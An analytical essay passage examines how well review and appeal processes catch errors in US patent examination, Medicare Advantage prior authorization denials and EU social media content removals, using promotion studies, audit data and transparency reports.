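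The office's finances give it another reason to grant patents. In fiscal 2016 it spent about $4,200 examining an average application but charged a large company only $1,600, and it covered much of the gap with fees it collects only after granting a patent. This incentive may well make the whole office too generous, but it can't explain why a particular examiner's grant rate jumps after a promotion, because the fees don't change with the examiner's grade.

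Supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise in grant rates. A more senior examiner reviews the work of everyone below the last two steps in the table. Examiners with partial signing authority can issue first letters without that review, and those in grade 14 can sign everything. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision.

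That is true, but the adjusted column is less reassuring than they suggest. Between grade 7 and ordinary grade 13, examiners lose 39% of their time per application and the grant rate rises by 5.0 points. Over the last two steps they lose only another 15%, yet the rate rises by 5.8 points. Time may matter more as it gets scarcer, or perhaps half the total effect comes from examiners who no longer have someone checking their work. The decline in obviousness rejections in particular favours the first explanation, since an examiner who was slacking could save effort on every kind of rejection.

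In one check of random assignment, the share of applications from large organisations rose by 4.5 percentage points between examiner grades 7 and 12, though it should not have depended on grade. The share was flat above grade 12, so the estimates for those grades are more reliable.

### Are the extra patents bad ones?

Owners have to pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, so Frakes and Wasserman checked how many did. Patents an examiner granted at grade 14 were 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed at four years than patents the same examiner granted at grade 7, and 42 points less likely at eight. Grade 14 patents also received fewer citations from later patents than those granted at the middle grades.

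The extra grants cannot explain all of the 42-point drop in the renewal rate, which comes only from patents issued between 2002 and 2005. By the estimates above, those grants would make up about a quarter of a grade 14 examiner's patents, so even if owners had abandoned every one, the rate would have fallen by about 26 points at most. Renewal also measures whether a patent is worth money to its owner, not whether the office should have granted it, and an invalid patent can be very valuable if it blocks a competitor.

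A better test is whether other patent offices approved the same inventions. Frakes and Wasserman's *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* covers 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards. Patents from grade 14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval abroad than those from grade 7 examiners. If a quarter of the grade 14 patents were extra and the rest were as good as the grade 7 patents, the extra ones must have been about 27 points less likely to win approval. That is a clear difference in quality, but many of the extra patents could still be sound.

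*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) applied the European test to drug patents. Drug companies usually patent the active ingredient first and later seek *secondary* patents on features such as the dose or the way a patient takes the drug. These can keep cheaper generic versions off the market for longer. Secondary patents also take more judgement to examine than active-ingredient patents, because chemical structures are easy to search for and the rules for judging them are fairly clear.

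The European office allowed 84% of the secondary patents in the sample and 92% of the active-ingredient patents. For secondary patents, the rate was about 10 points lower when a grade 14 examiner had handled the US application than when a grade 11 examiner had. For active-ingredient patents, the examiner's grade made no visible difference. Time pressure should produce this pattern, but the sample had only 624 active-ingredient patents, too few to establish that the two groups differ in this way.

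The study also included a test that did not involve promotions. In February 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application. The European allowance rate for secondary patents was 9.1 percentage points higher over the next two years than over the previous two. The test had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2010 could have contributed.

The size of these effects is puzzling. Two hours is about a tenth of a drug examiner's time, yet it seems to have helped almost as much as the 50% difference between grades 14 and 11. A single promotion lowered the European rate by 8.7 points over the following year, but quality fell for only two quarters and was back to its old level within a year. If such drops were permanent, three promotions would have lowered the rate by about 26 points, not 10.

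Frakes and Wasserman think that examiners keep improving with experience and that each promotion sets them back. But examiners may also adapt to having fewer hours per application or, as Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge, relax for a few months after a promotion. In either case, a permanent increase in hours would help less than the size of the initial drop implies.

### Pay examiners now or lawyers later

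Missed errors in patent examination can be priced, unlike those in most systems that rely on review, because bad patents can end in lawsuits whose costs are known.

In 2001 the law professor Mark Lemley used costs of this kind to argue against more careful examination. Few owners sue over their patents or license them, so most of the extra work would go into patents that never matter. He argued that it would be cheaper to let the courts look closely at the few that do, a policy he called "rational ignorance".

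Frakes and Wasserman's reply, *Irrational Ignorance*, calculates that doubling examiners' time per application would take 7.7 million more hours a year and cost $661 million. That is about $1,500 for each of the roughly 430,000 applications they finish annually.

To estimate the savings, Frakes and Wasserman again compared examiners at different grades. Applications that grade 14 examiners handled led to 1.78 times as many lawsuits as those that grade 7 examiners handled, and 3.55 times as many challenges before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board. On that basis, doubling the hours would prevent 44% of the lawsuits and 72% of the Board challenges. Because the savings would come years later, they discounted the savings by 3% a year, which left $491 million from lawsuits and $112 million from Board challenges.

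Those two add up to $603 million, which is less than the cost. The published total of $904 million also includes $301 million in lower fees for applicants' attorneys. Applications went through about half a round more of letters and replies at grade 14 than at grade 7, so longer examination might mean fewer rounds. But that estimate excludes applications with three or more rounds, and elsewhere in the same presentation Frakes and Wasserman say they conservatively assume no saving on attorneys. Without that saving, doubling the hours costs more than it saves on these figures alone.

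Their comparison of the two sides' assumptions shows where the disagreement lies.

| Effect of doubling examiners' hours | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower | 44% lower |
| Applicants' legal fees | Twice as high | No change, or $301 million lower |

Frakes and Wasserman's data imply that patent lawsuits cost about $1.3 billion a year. If Lemley's 10% estimate were right, doubling the hours would save only $130 million of that, and the plan would clearly fail. Frakes and Wasserman have better evidence on this point, since by their account Lemley was guessing. But their 44% estimate is still a doubtful extrapolation, because doubling the hours would give many examiners more time than anyone in the data had.

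The typical legal fee for answering an examiner's letter was between $1,800 and $3,000 in 2012. If tougher examination made each applicant pay for one more reply at $2,500, the total would be over $1 billion, more than the extra examiners would cost. Frakes and Wasserman found little sign that each round of correspondence would become more expensive, but they inferred this by comparing examiners at different grades, not by observing an actual increase in hours.

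In the rest of the calculation, costs and savings are nearly equal. Each pairing of a patent with a lawsuit costs about $235,000, and preventing one would take about $271,000 worth of examination, so small changes in the assumptions determine which is larger. A 7% discount rate reduces the savings on lawsuits and Board challenges to $502 million. Before discounting, the estimated savings on lawsuits range from $332 million to $882 million depending on how far cases go before they end, and reach $2.3 billion if much more money is at stake in them.

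Neither total includes the harm invalid patents do outside court, such as raising prices and blocking later inventions. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for more hours, while counting delay and wrongly refused patents would weaken it. According to USPTO's director, cutting the wait by one week adds about $35,000 to a US company's value on average. Frakes and Wasserman don't count a cost for delay. To avoid delay, the office would have to hire roughly 4,800 more full-time examiners, assuming each spends 1,600 hours a year on applications.

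The case for more examination time is much stronger for drug patents. Secondary patents that protect an approved drug are litigated nearly 100 times as often as ordinary patents. In the 2020 study, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for all 23,418 secondary drug applications a year would cost $20 million and save $44 million in litigation. The litigation savings alone would still cover the cost if the effect were half as large as they estimate.

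Generic drugs would also reach the market sooner. Across all the drugs approved in a year, the gain would add up to 18.5 years of earlier competition, assuming the courts would have achieved half of the full effect anyway. At that rate, the extra hours are worth paying for if one more year of generic competition for one drug is worth at least $1.08 million. (The estimate treats a European refusal as proof that the US patent was invalid, and it ignores the chance that a company would win a narrower patent instead.)

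Lemley's premise mostly holds here, because only about one secondary application in 57 leads to a patent that protects an approved drug. But mistakes on those few are so expensive that checking the other 56 is worth the money. Lemley's argument is strongest against spending more time on every application, and much weaker when the office can tell in advance which ones are likely to matter. Frakes and Wasserman have suggested giving extra time mainly to senior examiners, who have the least time per application and handle most of the applications.

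### Higher quotas since October 2025

USPTO has lengthened some examination times since the period these studies cover. It told Congress that examiners with the least time began to receive more in October 2019, and that it planned further increases for October 2020. According to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), the standard time for a grade 12 examiner now ranges from about 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology. The reduction for seniority has not changed, so a grade 14 examiner gets about 14 to 26 hours.

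Examiners still say they are short of time. Nearly 50 of them told GAO in focus groups that they put output ahead of quality (GAO, *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality*, 2025). The office replied that examiners have enough time and that keeping waits short requires some trade-off between time and quality (MLex, *USPTO responds to GAO report, says pendency comes with trade-offs*, 2025).

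In October 2025 the patent office began requiring examiners to meet 100% of their production target, up from 95%, to be rated "fully successful". Examiners who were only just meeting the old standard now have 5% less time per application, and Grade 15 examiners lost about 7%. The office also cut the extra time it allows for interviews and for reading long lists of documents from applicants. Lawyers feared that second interviews would become hard to get, but officials said in July 2026 that they remain available, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026).

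Robertson (2025) reports in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that some examiners expect quality to slip. The promotion study allows a rough estimate of how much. If halving the time raises the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, a 5% cut might raise it by one or two, adding about 4,000 to 8,500 patents a year. This estimate is probably too high because many examiners were already exceeding the old minimum.

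The office tightened supervision at the same time. Supervisors must now check every first letter from senior examiners before it goes out, and must do at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter instead of two. This may catch some of the errors that haste causes, but supervisors have to find time for it. A supervisor with ten senior examiners, each finishing 80 applications a year, would have about 15 first letters to check every week. Because both changes took effect together, a simple before-and-after comparison won't isolate the effect of the higher quota.

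The early results are mixed. According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026), the backlog of unexamined applications fell from 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision grew by 11% over the same period. Some of the work seems to have moved to later rounds. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests to continue examination after a final rejection have risen sharply, partly because of the office's progress on new applications.

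Examiners are also leaving at a higher rate, 7.6% a year compared with 2.9% in fiscal 2020. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload could keep that rate high. Unless the rate falls, GAO expects that the office won't meet its goal of a backlog under 599,000 applications until at least 2031.

The office is counting on AI to make up some of the time. It has expanded its use of AI search tools, and Barry Schindler, its acting commissioner for patents, said in October 2026 that AI agents could help shorten review to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). The examiners in the promotion study worked before these tools existed. If the tools find prior art much faster, having fewer hours per application may do less damage now than it did then.

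## Health insurance denials: appeals that few people file

Many patent applicants keep arguing with an examiner who refuses them, but in the private health plans that serve older and disabled Americans, fewer than one in eight refusals to cover treatment leads to an appeal. Insurers overturn about four-fifths of the denials that people appeal. These two figures alone can't show whether appeals correct most of the insurers' mistakes or hardly any.

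### Who decides, and who hears the appeal

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private insurers. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per person, so they keep more of the money when they pay for less care.

*Prior authorization* means the insurer must approve a service before the patient receives it. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need approval for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. The insurer's clinical staff check whether the service is medically necessary and meets Medicare's coverage rules.

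If an insurer refuses to cover care, the patient can go without it, pay out of pocket or appeal, and the patient's doctor can file the appeal. The same insurer reviews the appeal. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an outside contractor called an independent review entity, which therefore sees only cases that an insurer has refused twice.

### What the 2024 figures allow

The health policy organisation KFF compiled the government's data for 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The numbers of appeals and reversals below are calculated from its percentages.

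| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | – |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% |

Multiplying the last two percentages gives 0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, so appeals undid 9.3% of denials and left more than 90% in place.

If every reversal was right, the catch rate is 9.3% divided by the share of all denials that were wrong. Nobody knows that share.

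| Share of denials that were wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 9.3% (only the ones that insurers overturned) | 100% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80.7% (unappealed denials as bad as appealed ones) | 11.5% |
| 97.8% (every unappealed denial as well) | 9.5% |

The published counts are consistent with every row. In the fourth row, appealed denials are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, so the catch rate equals the appeal rate. Under that condition, an appeals process can catch errors only in proportion to the number of people who use it.

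If people are more likely to appeal when the insurer was wrong, as Shavell's model assumes, the catch rate is higher than 11.5%. That assumption may not hold for very sick patients. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, says that appealing is hard even on a good day and may be especially hard for people with cognitive decline. The patients with the strongest claims to care could therefore be among the least likely to appeal.

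The trend since 2019 gives a hint about the denials that nobody appeals. The appeal rate rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in every year. If people had been appealing only the clearest mistakes in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker. Had only 40% of them succeeded, for example, the overall reversal rate would have dropped to about 66%. So there were probably plenty of other denials that insurers would have overturned if someone had asked. (The mix of requests and the rules for deciding them also changed over those years, so this is no more than a hint.)

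Appeal rates also differ widely between insurers. Members of CVS Health's plans appealed 19.9% of denials in 2024, while members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6%. Kaiser overturned 51% of the denials that were appealed, so appeals reversed less than 1% of all its denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle more disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

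### An audit that included unappealed denials

A better estimate has to start from a sample of all denials. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services drew one for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It selected 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 were eligible for the study. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules reviewed the case files, and doctors examined the cases that depended on medical need.

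A review found that 13.3% of the denied requests it examined met Medicare's coverage rules (confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). One insurer had refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare has no such limit. In other cases, insurers demanded documents that they didn't need or already had.

The inspector general also checked whether insurers had reversed the wrong denials within three months. The sample contained 30 wrong denials, and insurers had reversed nine of them, or 30%. Scaling the sample up to all 12,273 denials that week gives an estimated 1,631 wrong denials, of which insurers reversed 343, a catch rate of 21%. The scaled-up rate is lower because the sample included relatively few cases from the insurers that denied the most. With only 30 wrong denials in the sample, the true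 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

Insurers reversed all seven of the wrong denials in the sample that were appealed. But with so few cases, an insurer that corrected only two-thirds of its errors on appeal would still reverse all seven about 6% of the time. Outside reviewers have also found errors that insurers missed. According to the American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018), they overturned some denials between 2014 and 2016 that insurers had upheld on appeal. Still, wrong denials in 2019 seem to have survived mainly because most were never appealed, so more careful appeal reviewers would have changed little.

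The audit also shows that counting every reversal as a corrected error can overstate the share of wrong denials that appeals catch. By KFF's figures, appeals overturned at least 6% of denials in 2019. Dividing that by 13.3%, the share of denials that were wrong, gives a catch rate of at least 45%, more than twice what the audit found. Probably about half of the reversals involved requests that had not met Medicare's rules on the original paperwork. The comparison is rough because the audit covered 15 insurers for one week, and sampling error could account for much of the gap. Still, dividing the 9.3% for 2024 by the same 13.3% does not establish that appeals now catch 70% of wrong denials.

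Two features of the audit may have made the insurers look better than they were. The reviewers were independent but not blind, because the case files contained the insurer's reasons for refusing. Also, three doctors had to agree that the care was necessary for a denial to count as wrong, while a single doctor could decide that the care was unnecessary.

A stricter definition of a wrong denial would lower the 13.3% figure. Insurers had based many of the denials on their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. Medicare officials said insurers may add criteria that don't contradict Medicare's rules, and the inspector general could not always tell whether a particular criterion was allowed.

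The inspector general also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. About 18% of those were wrong, and insurers had reversed 35% of the wrong ones within three months. In these cases, a doctor or hospital has already done the work and has billing staff who can pursue payment. That could explain the higher reversal rate, although the two estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

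A new audit could narrow the range for 2024 considerably. Suppose reviewers who knew neither the insurer's reasons nor the outcome examined 400 randomly chosen denials that nobody had appealed, and judged 10% of them wrong. Unappealed denials are 88.5% of the total, so the wrong ones would make up about 8.9% of all denials. If the reversals were all correct, the catch rate would be 9.3 ÷ (9.3 + 8.9), or 51%. Sampling error would leave a range of roughly 45% to 60%, instead of 9.5% to 100%. (This ignores the few wrong denials that insurers upheld on appeal.)

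At 30 minutes per file, those 400 reviews would take 200 hours. Rereading all 4.1 million denials would take about 2 million hours, a year's work for nearly 1,300 full-time reviewers. The auditors would also need to sample overturned denials to find out how many reversals had corrected a mistake.

### Nursing facilities and long-term hospitals

In June 2026 the inspector general published two reports on *post-acute care*, the care patients need after leaving an ordinary hospital. They cover decisions from June 2024 by 19 insurers with 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) combines their results. The last column is the product of the two before it.

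| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Denials undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Nursing facilities had by far the highest reversal rate, more than two and a half times the rate for long-term hospitals, but appeals overturned a similar share of all denials for both. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, and insurers decided every appeal correctly, appeals would have caught 36% of wrong denials for long-term hospitals and only 18% for nursing facilities, the lowest catch rate of the services compared.

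These differences are too large to be due to chance. Dehoff (2026) reports about 3,200 requests for long-term hospitals and 19,400 for rehabilitation, which implies roughly 750 and 3,200 appeals.

Healthcare Dive attributes the 95% average overturn rate largely to UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, which received 42% of the nursing facility appeals and reversed its denial in 99.7% of them. But based on these figures, the other insurers together appear to have reversed about 92% of the denials appealed to them, so the rate would have been very high even without UnitedHealth.

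A company that overturns 997 of every 1,000 appealed denials is barely distinguishing good appeals from bad ones. Whether a denied patient got approval for a nursing facility stay depended almost entirely on whether they appealed. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth made the first decision on half of all nursing facility requests across the 19 insurers. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that naviHealth denied 14% of requests, compared with 11% for insurers that made their own decisions and 9% for other contractors. Insurers later overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed.

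Even a successful appeal takes time. *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, reports that people appealing a nursing facility denial waited six days on average and that 17% waited ten or more. Most of them would have spent that time in a hospital bed. Some patients may accept a weaker alternative, such as nurse visits at home, because they can't wait.

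Because few denials are appealed, a high reversal rate also does little to make denials expensive for the insurer. Appeals overturned about 17 of every 100 nursing facility denials. Traditional Medicare pays an average of $16,000 for such a stay. At that price, the other 83 denials would save an insurer about $1.3 million, minus the cost of any care the patients received instead.

That calculation shows that insurers have a financial incentive to deny care, but not that they deny it for that reason. The inspector general found that for-profit and non-profit plans had different denial rates and suggested that money may partly explain the difference. After obtaining more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that insurers were intentionally using prior authorization to raise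 profits by targeting expensive post-acute stays.

### Why insurers overturn their own denials

The inspector general takes the nursing facility figures as a sign that insurers refused some patients necessary care, and is concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. The 2019 audit gives this interpretation some support because it found wrongly denied nursing facility stays. But the inspector general acknowledges that the 2026 data cannot show which denials were inappropriate.

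Another possibility, according to KFF, is that insurers overturn denials to protect their plans' star ratings, the government's public scores for quality. An insurer that upholds a denial must send the case to the independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's rating. If few people appeal, the insurer may prefer to grant every appeal rather than risk losing. In that case, some of the denials it overturned would have been correct.

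Figures from other kinds of insurance seem to support this. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people with low incomes, and 43% in individual policies sold on the federal marketplace. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to check their denials more closely on appeal, which would produce the same pattern without any unjustified reversals.

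UnitedHealth doesn't fit either version well. It overturned 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans, where no automatic outside review follows, while the other large Medicaid insurers that reported a comparable figure overturned between 22% and 48%. Company policy evidently also matters a great deal.

The theory that insurers give way also has to explain why they upheld most denials for long-term hospitals and rehabilitation, which were subject to the same outside review. Price may be the reason, because giving way costs more for this care than for a nursing facility. Traditional Medicare pays an average of $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay and $24,000 for rehabilitation. But patients may also have had weaker cases for the more intensive care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports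 that the share of appealed rehabilitation denials overturned ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, gave Connole a third explanation, which is that insurers often overturn a denial because the doctor's office has sent information missing from the original request. The first decision would then have been reasonable on the evidence available, as in many of the disability cases that judges allow after seeing new records.

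New paperwork surely accounts for some reversals. It would also explain why about half of the reversals in 2019 seem to have involved requests that did not meet Medicare's rules as first submitted. But the original paperwork can be adequate even when the doctor later sends more. In the 2019 sample, an 81-year-old with uterine cancer got a CT scan five weeks late, after the doctor appealed and sent more information. The inspector general's doctors concluded that the original request had contained enough.

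These explanations have different implications for unappealed denials. If the insurers' first reviewers are often wrong, many of the people who didn't appeal should have received the care. If insurers are reversing denials to avoid outside review, a high reversal rate is very weak evidence about whether those people should have received it. If documents were missing, many of them may have qualified for care but never proved it. Yaver's proposal that insurers give a reason for each reversal would help distinguish the three, although an insurer that reversed a denial to avoid outside review might not say so.

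### The apparent change in 2025

KFF's 2025 data show Medicare Advantage insurers with a denial rate of 12% and an overturn rate of 67%. These figures can't be compared with the 2024 rates of 7.7% and 80.7% because the two sets measure different things, so they don't show that insurers became much stricter in a single year.

The 2024 figures come from data that insurers report to the government, and they combine urgent and ordinary requests. The 2025 figures, 12% and 67%, cover only ordinary requests. KFF calculated them from percentages that six large insurers, covering 69% of members, had posted on their websites. It weighted the percentages by each insurer's membership because insurers didn't have to publish the number of requests.

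Weighting denial rates by membership instead of by requests makes a large difference. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two companies had equal membership, together they would have denied 6.4% of requests. Averaging their denial rates by membership gives 8.5% for the same decisions.

The same problem affects the reversal rate. Kaiser overturned only 40% of appealed denials in 2025, and the rate weights it by membership even though its members hardly ever appealed in 2024. Insurers may have changed their behaviour in 2025, but these figures can't show it. They also leave out the appeal rate, which is needed to calculate the share of all denials that were overturned on appeal.

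### Review time and automated decisions

Insurers now have to publish how long patients wait for a decision, but not how long anyone spends making it. In 2025 the median wait in Medicare Advantage was about a day for ordinary requests and about ten hours for urgent ones, well under the legal limits of 14 days and 72 hours. A doctor may spend an hour, a minute, or no time at all on a request that waits a day, so these waits aren't comparable to the two and a half hours that a Social Security judge spends on a case or the 19 hours that a patent examiner spends on an application.

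KFF thinks the short waits partly reflect artificial intelligence and electronic systems. Several insurers have promised to expand instant approvals by 2027. Faster approvals could leave reviewers more time for difficult requests, but insurers could instead employ fewer reviewers.

The evidence on automated denials is more contentious. Healthcare Dive reports that a 2024 Senate investigation found that denial rates rose steeply at UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS after they began using algorithmic tools to review requests. The timing alone doesn't show that the tools caused the rise. Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana allege that the companies used such tools to deny members care. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as artificial intelligence.

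Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization, but in January 2026 it began testing similar tools in six states. The trial uses artificial intelligence and other technology to review requests for a few services that Medicare considers vulnerable to fraud or waste.

The 2019 audit gives an example of an automated system preventing human review. One insurer's staff were supposed to check payment claims from providers with more than one taxpayer number. Its software failed to send them those claims, chose the wrong number for a physical therapist and denied a $108 claim. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

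## Removed social media posts: human review of automated decisions

On the largest social media platforms, software makes most decisions to remove posts, and a person may never look at a removed post unless someone complains. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of those removals involved no human review.

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software compares new posts with material Meta has removed before, and artificial intelligence estimates how likely a post is to break the rules. Depending on the result, the system leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human moderator. A user who disagrees can ask Meta to review the decision, and can then take the dispute to an outside body.

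### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives people in the EU a right to this second look. Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal complaint system for users whose posts were removed and for people who reported posts that were left up.

The text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". This is weaker than requiring a person to read every complaint. A platform could argue that software may propose the answers as long as staff oversee the process. Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the law also sets no specific rules on how many people a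 platform must employ to moderate content.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the courts. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

The largest platforms must also report on their moderation at least every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the required disclosures.

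The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's way of letting users challenge decisions does not comply with the Digital Services Act.

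### Facebook's removals, from first decision to last

Facebook's figures are among the easier ones to trace. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for late 2025 with the European Commission's database of individual decisions. For actions platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, Facebook's two totals agreed to within about 7%. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, while the database held fewer than 200,000.

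The table follows Facebook posts in the EU from January to June 2025, using Meta's counts.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed (81% automatically) | 23,800,120 | – |
| Complaints about removals | 2,253,559 | 9.5% |
| Posts restored after a complaint | 786,034 | 35% |

Meta therefore reversed about 3.3% of removals after complaints. This figure is approximate because some complaints concern posts that Meta removed in an earlier period. As with insurance denials, the counts alone are consistent with a catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

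Spam accounts for 46% of the removals, and spammers probably seldom complain. Without spam, users contested 14.5% of removals and Meta restored 5.3%.

Outside bodies issued only 491 decisions about Facebook in the same period, including disputes about suspended accounts and posts left up. They ruled against Meta in 295, or 60%. Meta had rejected about 1.5 million complaints about removed posts alone, so outside bodies issued at most about one decision on a removed post for every 3,000 rejections.

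The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide, compared with an average of 284 days for a Social Security hearing. That speed may mean software handles many of the complaints, but Meta's complaint tables don't show how many a person read.

### Where complaints succeed

The chance of getting a post back depended heavily on which rule Meta said it had broken.

| Rule | Removed automatically | Complaints per 100 removals | Posts restored per 100 complaints |
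|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55 |
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12 |

Users complained most often in some of the categories where they were least likely to win. This fits poorly with Shavell's theory that people appeal when they have been wronged. Someone whose political comment is removed may complain out of anger, whether or not it broke the rules. Hardly anyone complained about cybersecurity removals, and nearly everyone who did got the post back, a pattern similar to that for nursing facility denials. Many of the 97 in every 100 cybersecurity removals that drew no complaint may also have been wrong, or they may have been malicious links posted by people who knew a complaint would fail.

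Complaints also succeeded less often where people had made most of the original decisions. Meta's report lists 14 types of violation. In the four where software made fewer than half of the removals, Meta restored between 12% and 22% of contested posts. In the other ten, it restored between 21% and 94%.

Human moderators may make fewer mistakes than software. But the rules on bullying and hate also require more judgement than those on nudity, and a second reviewer may be reluctant to overrule a colleague on a close call. A blind second review of removals by both moderators and software would help separate these explanations.

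### Error rates that depend on complaints

Meta had to publish an error indicator for the first half of 2025. It reported an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram, which is the share of automated actions that it later reversed. Meta acknowledges that not every restored post was removed by mistake, and that it doesn't restore every post that was. A wrongful removal that nobody contests will usually count as correct.

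The rates for Facebook posts by language ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. All 24 were higher than the overall figure, probably because that figure includes automated account closures. Facebook closed more than 100 million accounts automatically, mostly for breaking its account integrity rules, and few of their owners complained. Meta listed no Irish-speaking moderators, yet the rate for Irish was only 6.3%, so a low rate does not prove that review was careful.

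Since July 2025, the EU's reporting template has also included *precision*, the share of a system's removals that were right, and *recall*, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. Trujillo and colleagues collected the results for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
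| YouTube, users' posts | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96% | 99.96% |

These are the platforms' own figures, and some are hard to believe. YouTube's two recall figures almost certainly do not measure the same thing. Facebook's 96% precision is close to 100% minus the earlier 4.1% overturn rate. If Meta calculated it that way, the figure again depends on the assumption that every removal Meta did not reverse was correct.

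TikTok's precision is also hard to reconcile with how often it reversed itself after complaints. It reported 259 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules in that half-year. If 2.4% were wrong, it made about 6.2 million mistakes. But Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed itself in 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million. Some of those reversals may concern older decisions or posts that TikTok had left up. If these don't explain the gap, either TikTok made more mistakes than its precision implies, or many reversals restored posts that its own checkers would have called correctly removed.

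Even the number of complaints can be uncertain. Maynard counts 7 million for YouTube in the half-year. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports, gives 66,675 a month, or about 400,000 over the same period.

### How long a moderator has

Platforms report how many moderators they have but not how long each decision takes. TikTok's headcount is enough to set a rough upper limit on that time.

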